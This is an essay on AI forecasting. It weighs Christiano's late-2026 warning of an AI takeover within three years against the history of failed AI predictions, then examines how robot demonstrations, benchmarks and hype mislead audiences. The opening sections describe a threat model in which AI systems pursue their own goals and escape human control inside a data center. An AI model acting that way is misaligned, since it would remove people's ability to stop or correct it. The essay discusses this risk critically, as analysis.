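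AI developers have not followed Minsky and Papert's advice to solve the problem of control first. Good set a similar condition for his ultraintelligent machine, that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Christiano thinks that no single current method has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at almost everything. The hope, as Patel summarizes it, is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving, so Good's condition has become the plan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn.

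### The argument from past failure

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In the interview with Patel he said that, at the current pace, there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year.

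Anyone who knows the history will be tempted to shrug. Spelled out, the argument for shrugging goes like this:

1. Between 1957 and 1970, leading AI researchers forecast human-level machines within about 10 to 35 years.
2. The dates passed without such a machine.
3. Today's short forecasts come from the same sort of people, reasoning in the same sort of way.
4. When forecasts of one kind have nearly always failed, the next one deserves little belief.
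5. So Christiano's warning deserves little belief.

The historical premises are true, but less evidence supports them than popular lists suggest. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists failed forecasts by Simon, Good and Minsky. It sorts every forecast as either "falsified" or "open", with no category for forecasts that came true, so the failure rate among settled forecasts is 100 percent by design. The site gives the wrong year for Simon's 1960 forecast and wrongly describes the second "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest, as under way by his deadline of 1985. The industry was still growing then, from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The site also presents the Minsky quotation as genuine without mentioning that he denied it.

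That last mistake matters because, without the disputed quotation, the early record contains no failed forecast by a leading researcher with a horizon as short as Christiano's. Simon's failed forecasts show that researchers misjudge what they can do in 10 or 20 years. They are weaker evidence about forecasts of two or three years, when a forecaster can already see most of the machines and money involved.

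The failures also came from very few people. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems. The popular picture of researchers promising human-level machines in 20 years, decade after decade, is therefore wrong for much of the period. The rule of succession, a rough formula, puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. Seven signed forecasts of human-level or better machines have clearly failed, which gives 11 percent. Good made four of them and Simon two, so counting forecasters instead gives three failures and 20 percent. Neither number is a serious estimate, but both are too large to justify ignoring a warning of catastrophe.

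Much depends on whether Christiano is reasoning as Simon did. Simon had a handful of programs and a feeling that they would generalize. Forecasters today can extrapolate from measurements. Between March and October 2026, the odds that OpenAI's agents would finish a two-to-four-hour task rose from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds grow by the same factor over the next seven months, the success rate will be about 71 percent in May 2027. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI is grading its own agents. Still, this projection can be checked within months, and Simon had no data in 1960 that would have allowed one like it.

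The skeptics' best reply is that a good measure of one ability can be a bad measure of another. Finishing an afternoon's research task is very different from taking over the world, and treating it as the first step would repeat the first-step fallacy. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) suspect that benchmark curves can't settle whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget". If it comes mostly from bigger budgets, it could end when the money runs out. They also argue that as systems learn more, the human contribution shifts, mostly to work that nobody measures. In OpenAI's figures, that could include choosing a suitable task and describing it clearly enough for an agent to start.

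Brooks (2026), in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, compares neural networks to steam power, which transformed the world repeatedly for about 200 years and then, around 1900, stopped being the best answer to new problems. Neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward) may reach the same point, though he says nobody knows when. The comparison is a good reason for humility, but it gives little reason to expect a halt soon. Brooks gives the learning methods a history of 80 years, and 80 years after the first widely used steam engine of 1712, there were still no practical steamships, locomotives or turbines. Brooks also argues that a new technology needs roughly a human lifetime to reshape the world's economy. That is a strong objection to forecasts of robots in every home by 2030, but it has less force against Christiano, who worries about systems that could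 become uncontrollable inside a data center before most of the economy has adopted them.

Motives have changed too, in some ways for the worse. In 1982 Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, said that when money was scarce researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". AI companies today have far more to gain from seeming close to a breakthrough. But Christiano and Pachocki are using their forecasts to argue for slowing down, so fundraising seems an unlikely motive. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, so he is not a detached observer, although he told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen.

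Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on a test of competition mathematics. They expected about 13 percent by the middle of 2022, and the best system scored 50 percent. Lowering their forecast to correct for overoptimism like Simon's would have made it less accurate.

Christiano's remarks are well documented, because he spoke in public and Patel recorded their interview. His exact wording matters because press coverage can distort it. The subtitle of Wells's article says that AI "will probably kill most of us", but Wells quotes Christiano as saying that, for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. The most likely of many causes can easily have a probability below one half. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) was closer with "a three-year alarm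 bell".

The failure of the old forecasts is a reason to discount new ones somewhat, particularly those that depend on robots' hands, but it isn't enough on its own to dismiss them. Cutting Christiano's 50 percent estimate to a fifth would still leave a 10 percent chance of takeover in three years, far more than anyone accepts from a power station or an airliner. The more serious doubt is whether agents that speed up research will lead to systems that nobody can stop. That step hasn't been measured, and the history of the 1960s can't settle the question either way.

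Christiano's forecast is also harder to score than Simon's, because he gave a probability. If November 2029 comes without a takeover, that will favor a skeptic's estimate of 1 percent over an estimate of 50 percent by only about two to one (0.99/0.5). And his 50 percent estimate applies only if development goes ahead at full speed, so it can't be tested if governments or companies slow development down, as he hopes.

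## Robot demonstrations and what audiences conclude from them

Most of Life's readers could judge a forecast of human-level machines only by what machines could already do, and the magazine's November 1970 story described one robot doing one errand. The public still meets robots mainly through demonstrations, where the makers choose the task and the setting and the audience has to guess what else the machine could do.

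### From one task to many

People who see a robot do one task usually guess what else it can do by thinking of a person who can do that task. A person who can find a ramp, push it against a platform and go up it can also use stairs, carry a tray and explain what he is doing. These abilities go together because nearly everyone has a similar brain and body and years of practice at ordinary life. Engineers may have built a robot only to use the ramp, so its success at that is little evidence that it can use stairs.

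Rodney Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that people who watch an AI system perform a task "immediately estimate its general competence in areas that seem related", usually much too generously. He calls this mistake confusing performance, which is what a machine did on one task, with competence, which is the wider ability a person would need to do the same thing.

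Brooks (2015) described two programs in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. A chess program could beat any human player but couldn't explain why one move was better than another, so it couldn't teach the game. A program that labeled pictures could correctly identify a baby with a stuffed toy, but it could locate the baby only roughly. It might have given the same label to a jumble of baby parts, and it would have been useless for guiding a robot to hold a bottle in the right place for the baby.

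The distinction has lasted better than the examples, since today's models can usually point to the baby. Brooks also wrote, in the essay on his three laws, that large language models "cannot reason at all", which is very hard to maintain now that AI systems settle open problems in mathematics. He seems to have made the opposite mistake, taking particular failures as proof of a general inability.

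Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016) is an interview with John Markoff of The New York Times. He had covered a robot contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, under the headline "Relax, The Terminator is Far Away". Most of the robots couldn't open a door, and many fell over. Markoff said that watching them supported the view that people vastly overstated the prospects for self-aware thinking machines. He was right about the robots, but their trouble with doors didn't show how soon other machines would be doing research mathematics.

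*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how poorly human ability predicts machine ability by testing people and 18 AI models on questions meant to be easy for people. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the types that people found harder tended to be easier for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

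The number may exaggerate the difference, because the question writers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and the people answered a larger set than the 18 models did. It is still a good reason to distrust comparisons like Darrach's, which judge a robot by a task that would be hard for a four-year-old.

The first-step fallacy is a related mistake about the future, in which people take an early success for a step towards general intelligence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) attributes the term to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and credits Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, with comparing the mistake to climbing a tree to reach the moon.

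Mitchell's modern examples are IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. People had described each as a step towards a much more general system. Deep Blue's special hardware for chess led to no such system, but GPT-3 was an early step towards today's far more capable models, which developers built along the same lines. An impressive demonstration alone therefore can't show whether an approach will lead much further or is already near its limit.

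The names researchers give their programs can mislead in the same way as a film. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", such as calling the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and then trying to convince somebody that it understood anything. Darrach's claim that Shakey had an "ego" would fail that test. SRI's programmers sometimes chose more modest names, such as "bumblethru" for the step that took Shakey through an open doorway, which appears in a diagram that Kuipers and colleagues reprint.

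Brooks bases his views on decades of building and selling robots, and he cites no experiments on audiences. Researchers could test those views by showing the same clip to randomly chosen groups, telling only some of them how many takes it needed or that a person was steering, and asking everyone what else the robot could do. The results would still reveal little about the effect of the Life article, because its readers never saw Shakey move. They had only photographs and a description by a writer who had probably not seen the whole errand himself.

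### What the viewer doesn't see

Viewers of a robot video rarely learn how many attempts it took or whether the method works anywhere else. Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that most robots in the news are laboratory demonstrations, in which graduate students do everything they can to help the machine complete its task. Some videos are sped up many times, and in others a person is operating the robot remotely.

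Makers of an unreliable robot can still get a perfect video if they film enough takes. If the robot succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one good take in ten is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. Brooks uses the same figure for how often a robot on sale has to work. A viewer who sees only the good take can't tell whether the robot fails half the time or is ready for customers.

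Brooks thinks it takes at least ten years of steady improvement to get from a laboratory demonstration to 99.9 percent reliability, and about ten more years for each additional nine after the decimal point. This rule of thumb is based only on his own career, but the decades between Shakey and the first robots in ordinary warehouses fit it.

Audiences can easily overlook an engineered environment because it just looks tidy. Few visitors to SRI would have guessed that the color of the blocks was a compromise between the needs of the robot's camera and those of its range finder. Audiences can also easily misread a robot's movements. In IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone*, Hart recalls that Shakey would sometimes stop what it was doing and spin repeatedly. The team eventually traced this to a routine for unwinding the cable that had tethered the robot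 to the ceiling before it had a radio link. A reporter who already felt that Shakey was thinking when it stood still might well have interpreted the spinning as a search.

In a demonstration by teleoperation, a person chooses the robot's movements, so the audience learns about its motors, joints and hands, but nothing about its ability to act alone. The demonstration can still be worth seeing, because a robot doesn't have to be intelligent to be useful. After the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, remotely operated Packbots from iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, opened doors and climbed staircases covered in rubble. They pointed their cameras at gauges where the radiation was too dangerous for people.

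Demonstrations can mislead when a company hides the operator. In his essay on AI, Brooks describes a large online seller's supermarkets, where customers could pick up goods and walk out without paying at a till. According to him, each customer required an hour or more of work by people in India, who watched and rewatched videos to see what had gone into the basket. He also wrote that remote staff were helping San Francisco's driverless cars out of trouble every couple of minutes. Brooks gives no source for either figure, and he runs a robot company himself, but his examples are a good reason to ask how often a person has to step in during any demonstration.

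Customers often help machines work without realizing it. A search engine can still work when eight of its ten results are useless, because the user picks out the good ones. When a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on a rug, its owner lifts it off.

### Once, or every time

Kelly and colleagues designed their test to measure the difference between what a model can do at its best and what it does reliably. They wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and asked every model each question six times.

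The same six answers can produce very different scores. If a model gets five of the six right, its usual score, for a single try, is 83 percent. Its chance of at least one success in four tries is 100 percent, because any four of the answers include at least three correct ones. Its chance of four successes in four tries is 33 percent, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four answers leave out the wrong one.

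The strictest measure in the study requires 16 correct answers, four for each of the four related questions:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

All five models were almost certain to get at least one of the 16 right. Someone demonstrating even the weakest model could therefore have found a correct answer in nearly every set of questions, but a customer who needed all 16 answers to be right would not have got them four times out of five.

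On average, about half of the lost reliability came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions it got right only on some runs. Visual errors, most often misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. That is discouraging for robotics, because robots have to see before they can act, although these models only answered questions about still images and did not control any machinery.

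People aren't perfectly reliable either. Four people answered the first question in each set and got 90.8 percent right, less than the best models scored on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so their study doesn't show whether people are more consistent than models. It does show that one good answer, like one good take of a robot demonstration, is weak evidence that the next will be good.

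### The perceptron in 1958

The US Navy staged one of the first major AI demonstrations 12 years before the Life article, to show the perceptron, an early neural network. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, designed it. Rosenblatt (1958) explained the design in the laboratory's magazine. Light-sensitive points connect at random to a layer of "association units", which connect to a response unit that outputs either 1 or 0. One group of association units pushes the output towards 1 and an equal group pushes it towards 0.

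To teach the machine to tell squares from circles, the experimenter shows it a square and forces the answer 1, which strengthens the active units in the first group. The experimenter does the same for circles with the answer 0. A new square tends to activate more of the units strengthened by earlier squares than of those strengthened by circles, so the answer is usually 1.

Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 association units in each group, after being shown 100 squares and 100 circles, should be right 92 percent of the time on those shapes and 85 percent on new ones. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. He reported that computer simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions. This was a good result for such a simple machine, and evidence that a network could learn from examples.

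Rosenblatt opened the article by announcing the coming "birth" of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The perceptron he had just taught to recognize squares and circles needed an experimenter to force the right answer 100 to 200 times for each shape. He admitted that if left to itself, it would end up giving the same answer to everything it was shown. His opening claim can only have applied to some modified version.

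The Navy made the same claim in almost the same words. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) stated that Rosenblatt had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the concept of such a system, although the machine was still about a year from completion and existed only as a simulation on an IBM 704. The newsletter went only to government agencies, contractors and contributors, so the Navy, which funded the work, was making very large claims to technical readers as well as to newspapers.

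The public demonstration took place on 7 July 1958 at the US Weather Bureau in Washington, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. A book description on the Open Book Collective's site places it in neighboring Maryland. The audience saw a five-ton general-purpose computer carry out a very simple image recognition task. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence".

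The newsletter mentions recognizing shapes, people and voices, but nothing about walking or consciousness. Either someone from the Navy made those much bigger claims to reporters, or the newspaper added them. Another paper's headline was "Shades of Frankenstein!" According to the Open Book Collective's description, the financial supporters, the press and Rosenblatt himself all oversold the machine. The public's conclusion was "You can build a brain," according to Kilian Weinberger, a Cornell computer scientist quoted in Smithsonian Magazine.

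Rosenblatt thought that "very slight modifications" would enable a perceptron to recognize speech and movement. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving how limited simple perceptrons were. Neural networks did eventually become good at speech, but only after decades of new methods, much more data and far faster computers. Machines can now walk, talk, see and write, the first four of the six abilities that the Times listed. They don't reproduce themselves, and nobody has settled whether any machine is conscious.

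### Shakey's film and the promise of a robot's looks

SRI's film about Shakey seems to have misled people less than Life's story did. At the 2015 celebration of the robot, Feigenbaum said that an original video left people with the memory of Shakey "slowly and laboriously" modeling its surroundings and crossing one large room. Bill Gates remembered "vision, modeling, planning", which is a fair summary of the project. Both men were unusually well equipped to understand the film, so their memories may not represent those of an ordinary audience. But a 25-minute film can include the slow parts, and anyone who had watched Shakey compute would have had trouble believing Darrach's figure of four miles an hour.

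Viewers could not see the project's most useful results in any film. To find routes for the robot, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael developed a method called A* (pronounced "A star"). For each point on a possible route, it adds the distance from the start to an estimate of the distance left to the goal, then explores the point with the lowest total next. They proved that under the right conditions it finds the shortest path while examining as few alternatives as possible. The leading journals rejected their paper. Most route-finding programs for maps and many video games now use some version of A*.

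The Mars rover Curiosity also uses software descended from Shakey's, so a version of that software has explored another planet, much as Darrach imagined, except that people are in charge. At a 2017 ceremony for Shakey, Matt Heverly, who led the team driving Curiosity, called the robot "just a fancy rock hammer" and said that people were doing the exploring.

Brooks argues that a robot's appearance leads people to expect certain abilities. A Roomba, iRobot's disk-shaped vacuum cleaner, obviously can't climb stairs or wash windows, so nobody is disappointed when it doesn't. A more glamorous robot may attract investors but disappoints its customers. By this standard, Shakey's appearance gave people little reason to expect much, since it had no arms and Hart compared it to "a washing machine on wheels". Life created high expectations through the text around the photographs, beginning with the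 word "person" in the title.

Humanoid robots can seem more intelligent than they are. In 1993 a large Japanese company asked Feigenbaum to evaluate a big humanoid robot that its laboratory had been developing for several years. It moved fluidly, walked without falling and could climb stairs, and he found it rather scary. But it couldn't solve problems or pursue a goal, although it had plenty of room inside for a computer. Feigenbaum knew to ask what the robot could decide for itself, but somebody who saw it next to Shakey would probably have mistaken it for the more intelligent one.

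As head of the robotics laboratory Willow Garage, Steve Cousins helped create the PR2, a $400,000 robot with arms. When people asked what it would do, the answer was "Well, anything", which he came to see as a bad answer. His next company, Savioke, made a hotel delivery robot called Relay, and its designers deliberately gave it beeps and whistles instead of a voice. Cousins said that if it talked, guests would ask it to bring them a gin and tonic, which it couldn't do. The design applied Brooks's point about performance and competence. Shakey accepted typed English, and readers who learned that its vocabulary was about 100 words could easily have imagined a conversation.

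### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the best argument against dismissing robot demonstrations. In 2005, Stanley, a car that Stanford researchers had fitted with sensors and computers, drove itself across the Mojave Desert in a DARPA race. By November 2014, Google's experimental cars had covered more than 700,000 miles with test drivers on board. Observers who concluded from these demonstrations that cars would someday carry passengers without a driver were right.

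Mitchell collects three predictions about self-driving cars for 2020. The Guardian said in 2015 that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and Business Insider predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promised more than a million cars with full self-driving within a year. None of these predictions had come true when Mitchell wrote in mid-2021.

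Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. About 21 years after Stanley's desert drive, Waymo runs a working service, but a much smaller one than was forecast in the headlines. If each car gives 20 rides a day, half a million rides a week takes about 3,600 cars, or one for every 2,800 cars that Business Insider forecast.

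The delay came largely from what Brooks calls the long tail, the huge number of rare situations that a car eventually meets on open roads. His examples include tumbleweeds, plastic bags and sheets of styrofoam. Human drivers handle these using general knowledge unrelated to driving, but engineers may have to find and solve each problem separately. In San Francisco, driverless cars drove into fire scenes and stopped, sometimes on top of the hoses, and firefighters had no way to move them. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure, and the company then paused its freeway rides nationwide.

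Rare failures become a bigger problem as a self-driving car service grows. At half a million rides a week, a service that works 99.9 percent of the time still fails on 500 of them, and one that works 99.99 percent of the time fails on 50. A desert race against other experimental cars could show almost nothing about failures that rare.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's view that the world was not on the verge of replacing human drivers everywhere. Nearly two years later, Brooks is still right, because driverless service is available only in selected cities. He also recommends putting "boxes" around AI systems, meaning controls on where people use them. Limiting the service to chosen cities, and sometimes keeping it off freeways, is one such box, and it is a large part of how the demonstration became a business.

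The lack of a demonstration can also be informative. In 2017 Brooks criticized a forecast that machines would soon take over most of the work in several physical jobs. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) reprints a passage in which he asked how many robots were doing those jobs and how many realistic demonstrations there had been; the answer to both was zero. If a good demonstration usually comes ten years or more before a product, a forecaster who can't point to one should expect to wait even longer for the product.

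### Did exaggeration bring the cutbacks?

In many accounts of AI's history, researchers promise too much, funders pay, the machines fall short, and the funders withdraw. On a panel in 1984, when the field was flourishing, McDermott described how this might happen again, in what he called an "AI winter". In his scenario, driverless vehicles would fail, every startup would fail with them, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because "you can't get money for anything connected with AI".

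The end of the Shakey project only partly fits this account. Hart wrote that the project stopped in 1972 because the funding climate had changed, though the team still had plenty of ideas. He blamed the Mansfield amendment, which required military research to have a direct military purpose. Congress passed it in 1969, a year before Darrach's Life article, so the article can't have caused it. Nilsson recalled that the first contract was worth about $300,000 for some 18 months and that funding continued through 1971, about a year after the article appeared, before DARPA said "no more robots".

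To continue working on the software despite the ban, the researchers had a person take the robot's place and follow the computer's instructions. According to Nilsson, this kept them going for a couple of years, until DARPA "saw through that".

Funding for AI at SRI continued. Feigenbaum said that DARPA's support shifted from robotics to programs built on expert knowledge and programs that understood speech, and that SRI did first-rate work in both. DARPA seems much more likely to have wanted something useful sooner than to have lost faith in AI because of exaggerated claims, since it moved its money to other AI projects.

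Disappointment may still have played some part. Hart and Nilsson had good reason to prefer an explanation that blamed Congress, but Hart acknowledged that Shakey's abilities "didn't reach the level of the initial aspirations". Those aspirations were partly military. Nilsson remembered that somebody had imagined dropping the robot on a road in China to count tanks. Once the law required a military purpose, a robot that needed painted blocks and a smooth floor was hard to justify. If exaggeration hurt Shakey, the promises in SRI's own proposals probably did more harm than anything in a magazine.

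Other funding cuts were more directly tied to unkept promises. Muehlhauser cites a standard textbook's account of machine translation, in which an advisory committee reported in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The US government then canceled all its funding for translation projects. The same textbook says that funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing after Minsky and Papert's 1969 book. That decline was largely due to the book's mathematical argument, though the perceptron's earlier publicity probably contributed.

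Mitchell links sharp funding cuts in Britain and the United States to critical reviews that appeared in both countries in 1973, including the Lighthill report in Britain. But Nilsson, whose history Muehlhauser also quotes, thought that the promise of applications had kept overall funding up, and he called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". The disagreement is partly about whose funding to count, since a researcher who had lost a robot would have remembered the 1970s very differently from one who had just started an expert-systems company.

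Cutbacks can also cause hype. In 1982, Patrick Winston complained that scarce money had driven researchers to exaggerate. If he was right, hype and cutbacks would appear together even if hype never caused a cut. Published forecasts give his explanation little support, because the boldest ones date from 1957 to 1970, when the field was growing, and few experts promised human-level machines after 1973, when funding was tighter. He may have been thinking of grant proposals, which the public seldom sees.

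The slump of the late 1980s is the clearest case of disappointment leading to a cutback. Companies had bought expert systems that broke down in unfamiliar situations, because the specialists who supplied the rules relied on common sense that nobody had written into the program. Shakey had almost no paying customers, but the companies that bought expert systems could see for themselves that the products didn't work well enough. A new AI winter began about five years after McDermott's warning. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications, much as McDermott had predicted.

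### Who raised the expectations

Darrach deserves a good deal of the blame for how Life portrayed Shakey, but experts in the field had already made remarkable predictions. In 1961 even Claude Shannon, usually one of the more cautious, said he confidently expected the laboratories to produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years. Shakey was built within that time, and a magazine writer looking for the robot Shannon had predicted could easily have persuaded himself that he had found it.

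The perceptron's inventor and funder put their largest claim in writing the same summer as the headlines. One of the three predictions about driverless cars that Mitchell quotes came from the head of a company selling the technology. Markoff, after decades as a reporter, said of AI, "this is a field that routinely over-promises". He had an interest in defending the press, but he was also criticizing people whose cooperation he needed.

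Warnings can raise expectations as much as advertisements do. Robohub's interviewer suggested to Markoff that remarks about people becoming the machines' pets also over-promise what AI can do, "albeit in a negative way". That criticism fits the second half of the Life article, where the danger depends on abilities that no machine of 1970 was close to having. It doesn't justify dismissing warnings in general, because some concern abilities that machines now have.

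Brooks writes that the companies behind campus delivery robots, which remote workers help steer, are really selling universities "the appearance of being at the forefront of technology adoption". A university that wants to look modern has little reason to ask how many workers are involved.

Usually only the researchers know how often a machine fails, so they are best able to correct an inflated impression of it. Rosen corrected the impression of Shakey, but in a conference paper that few of Life's readers probably saw.
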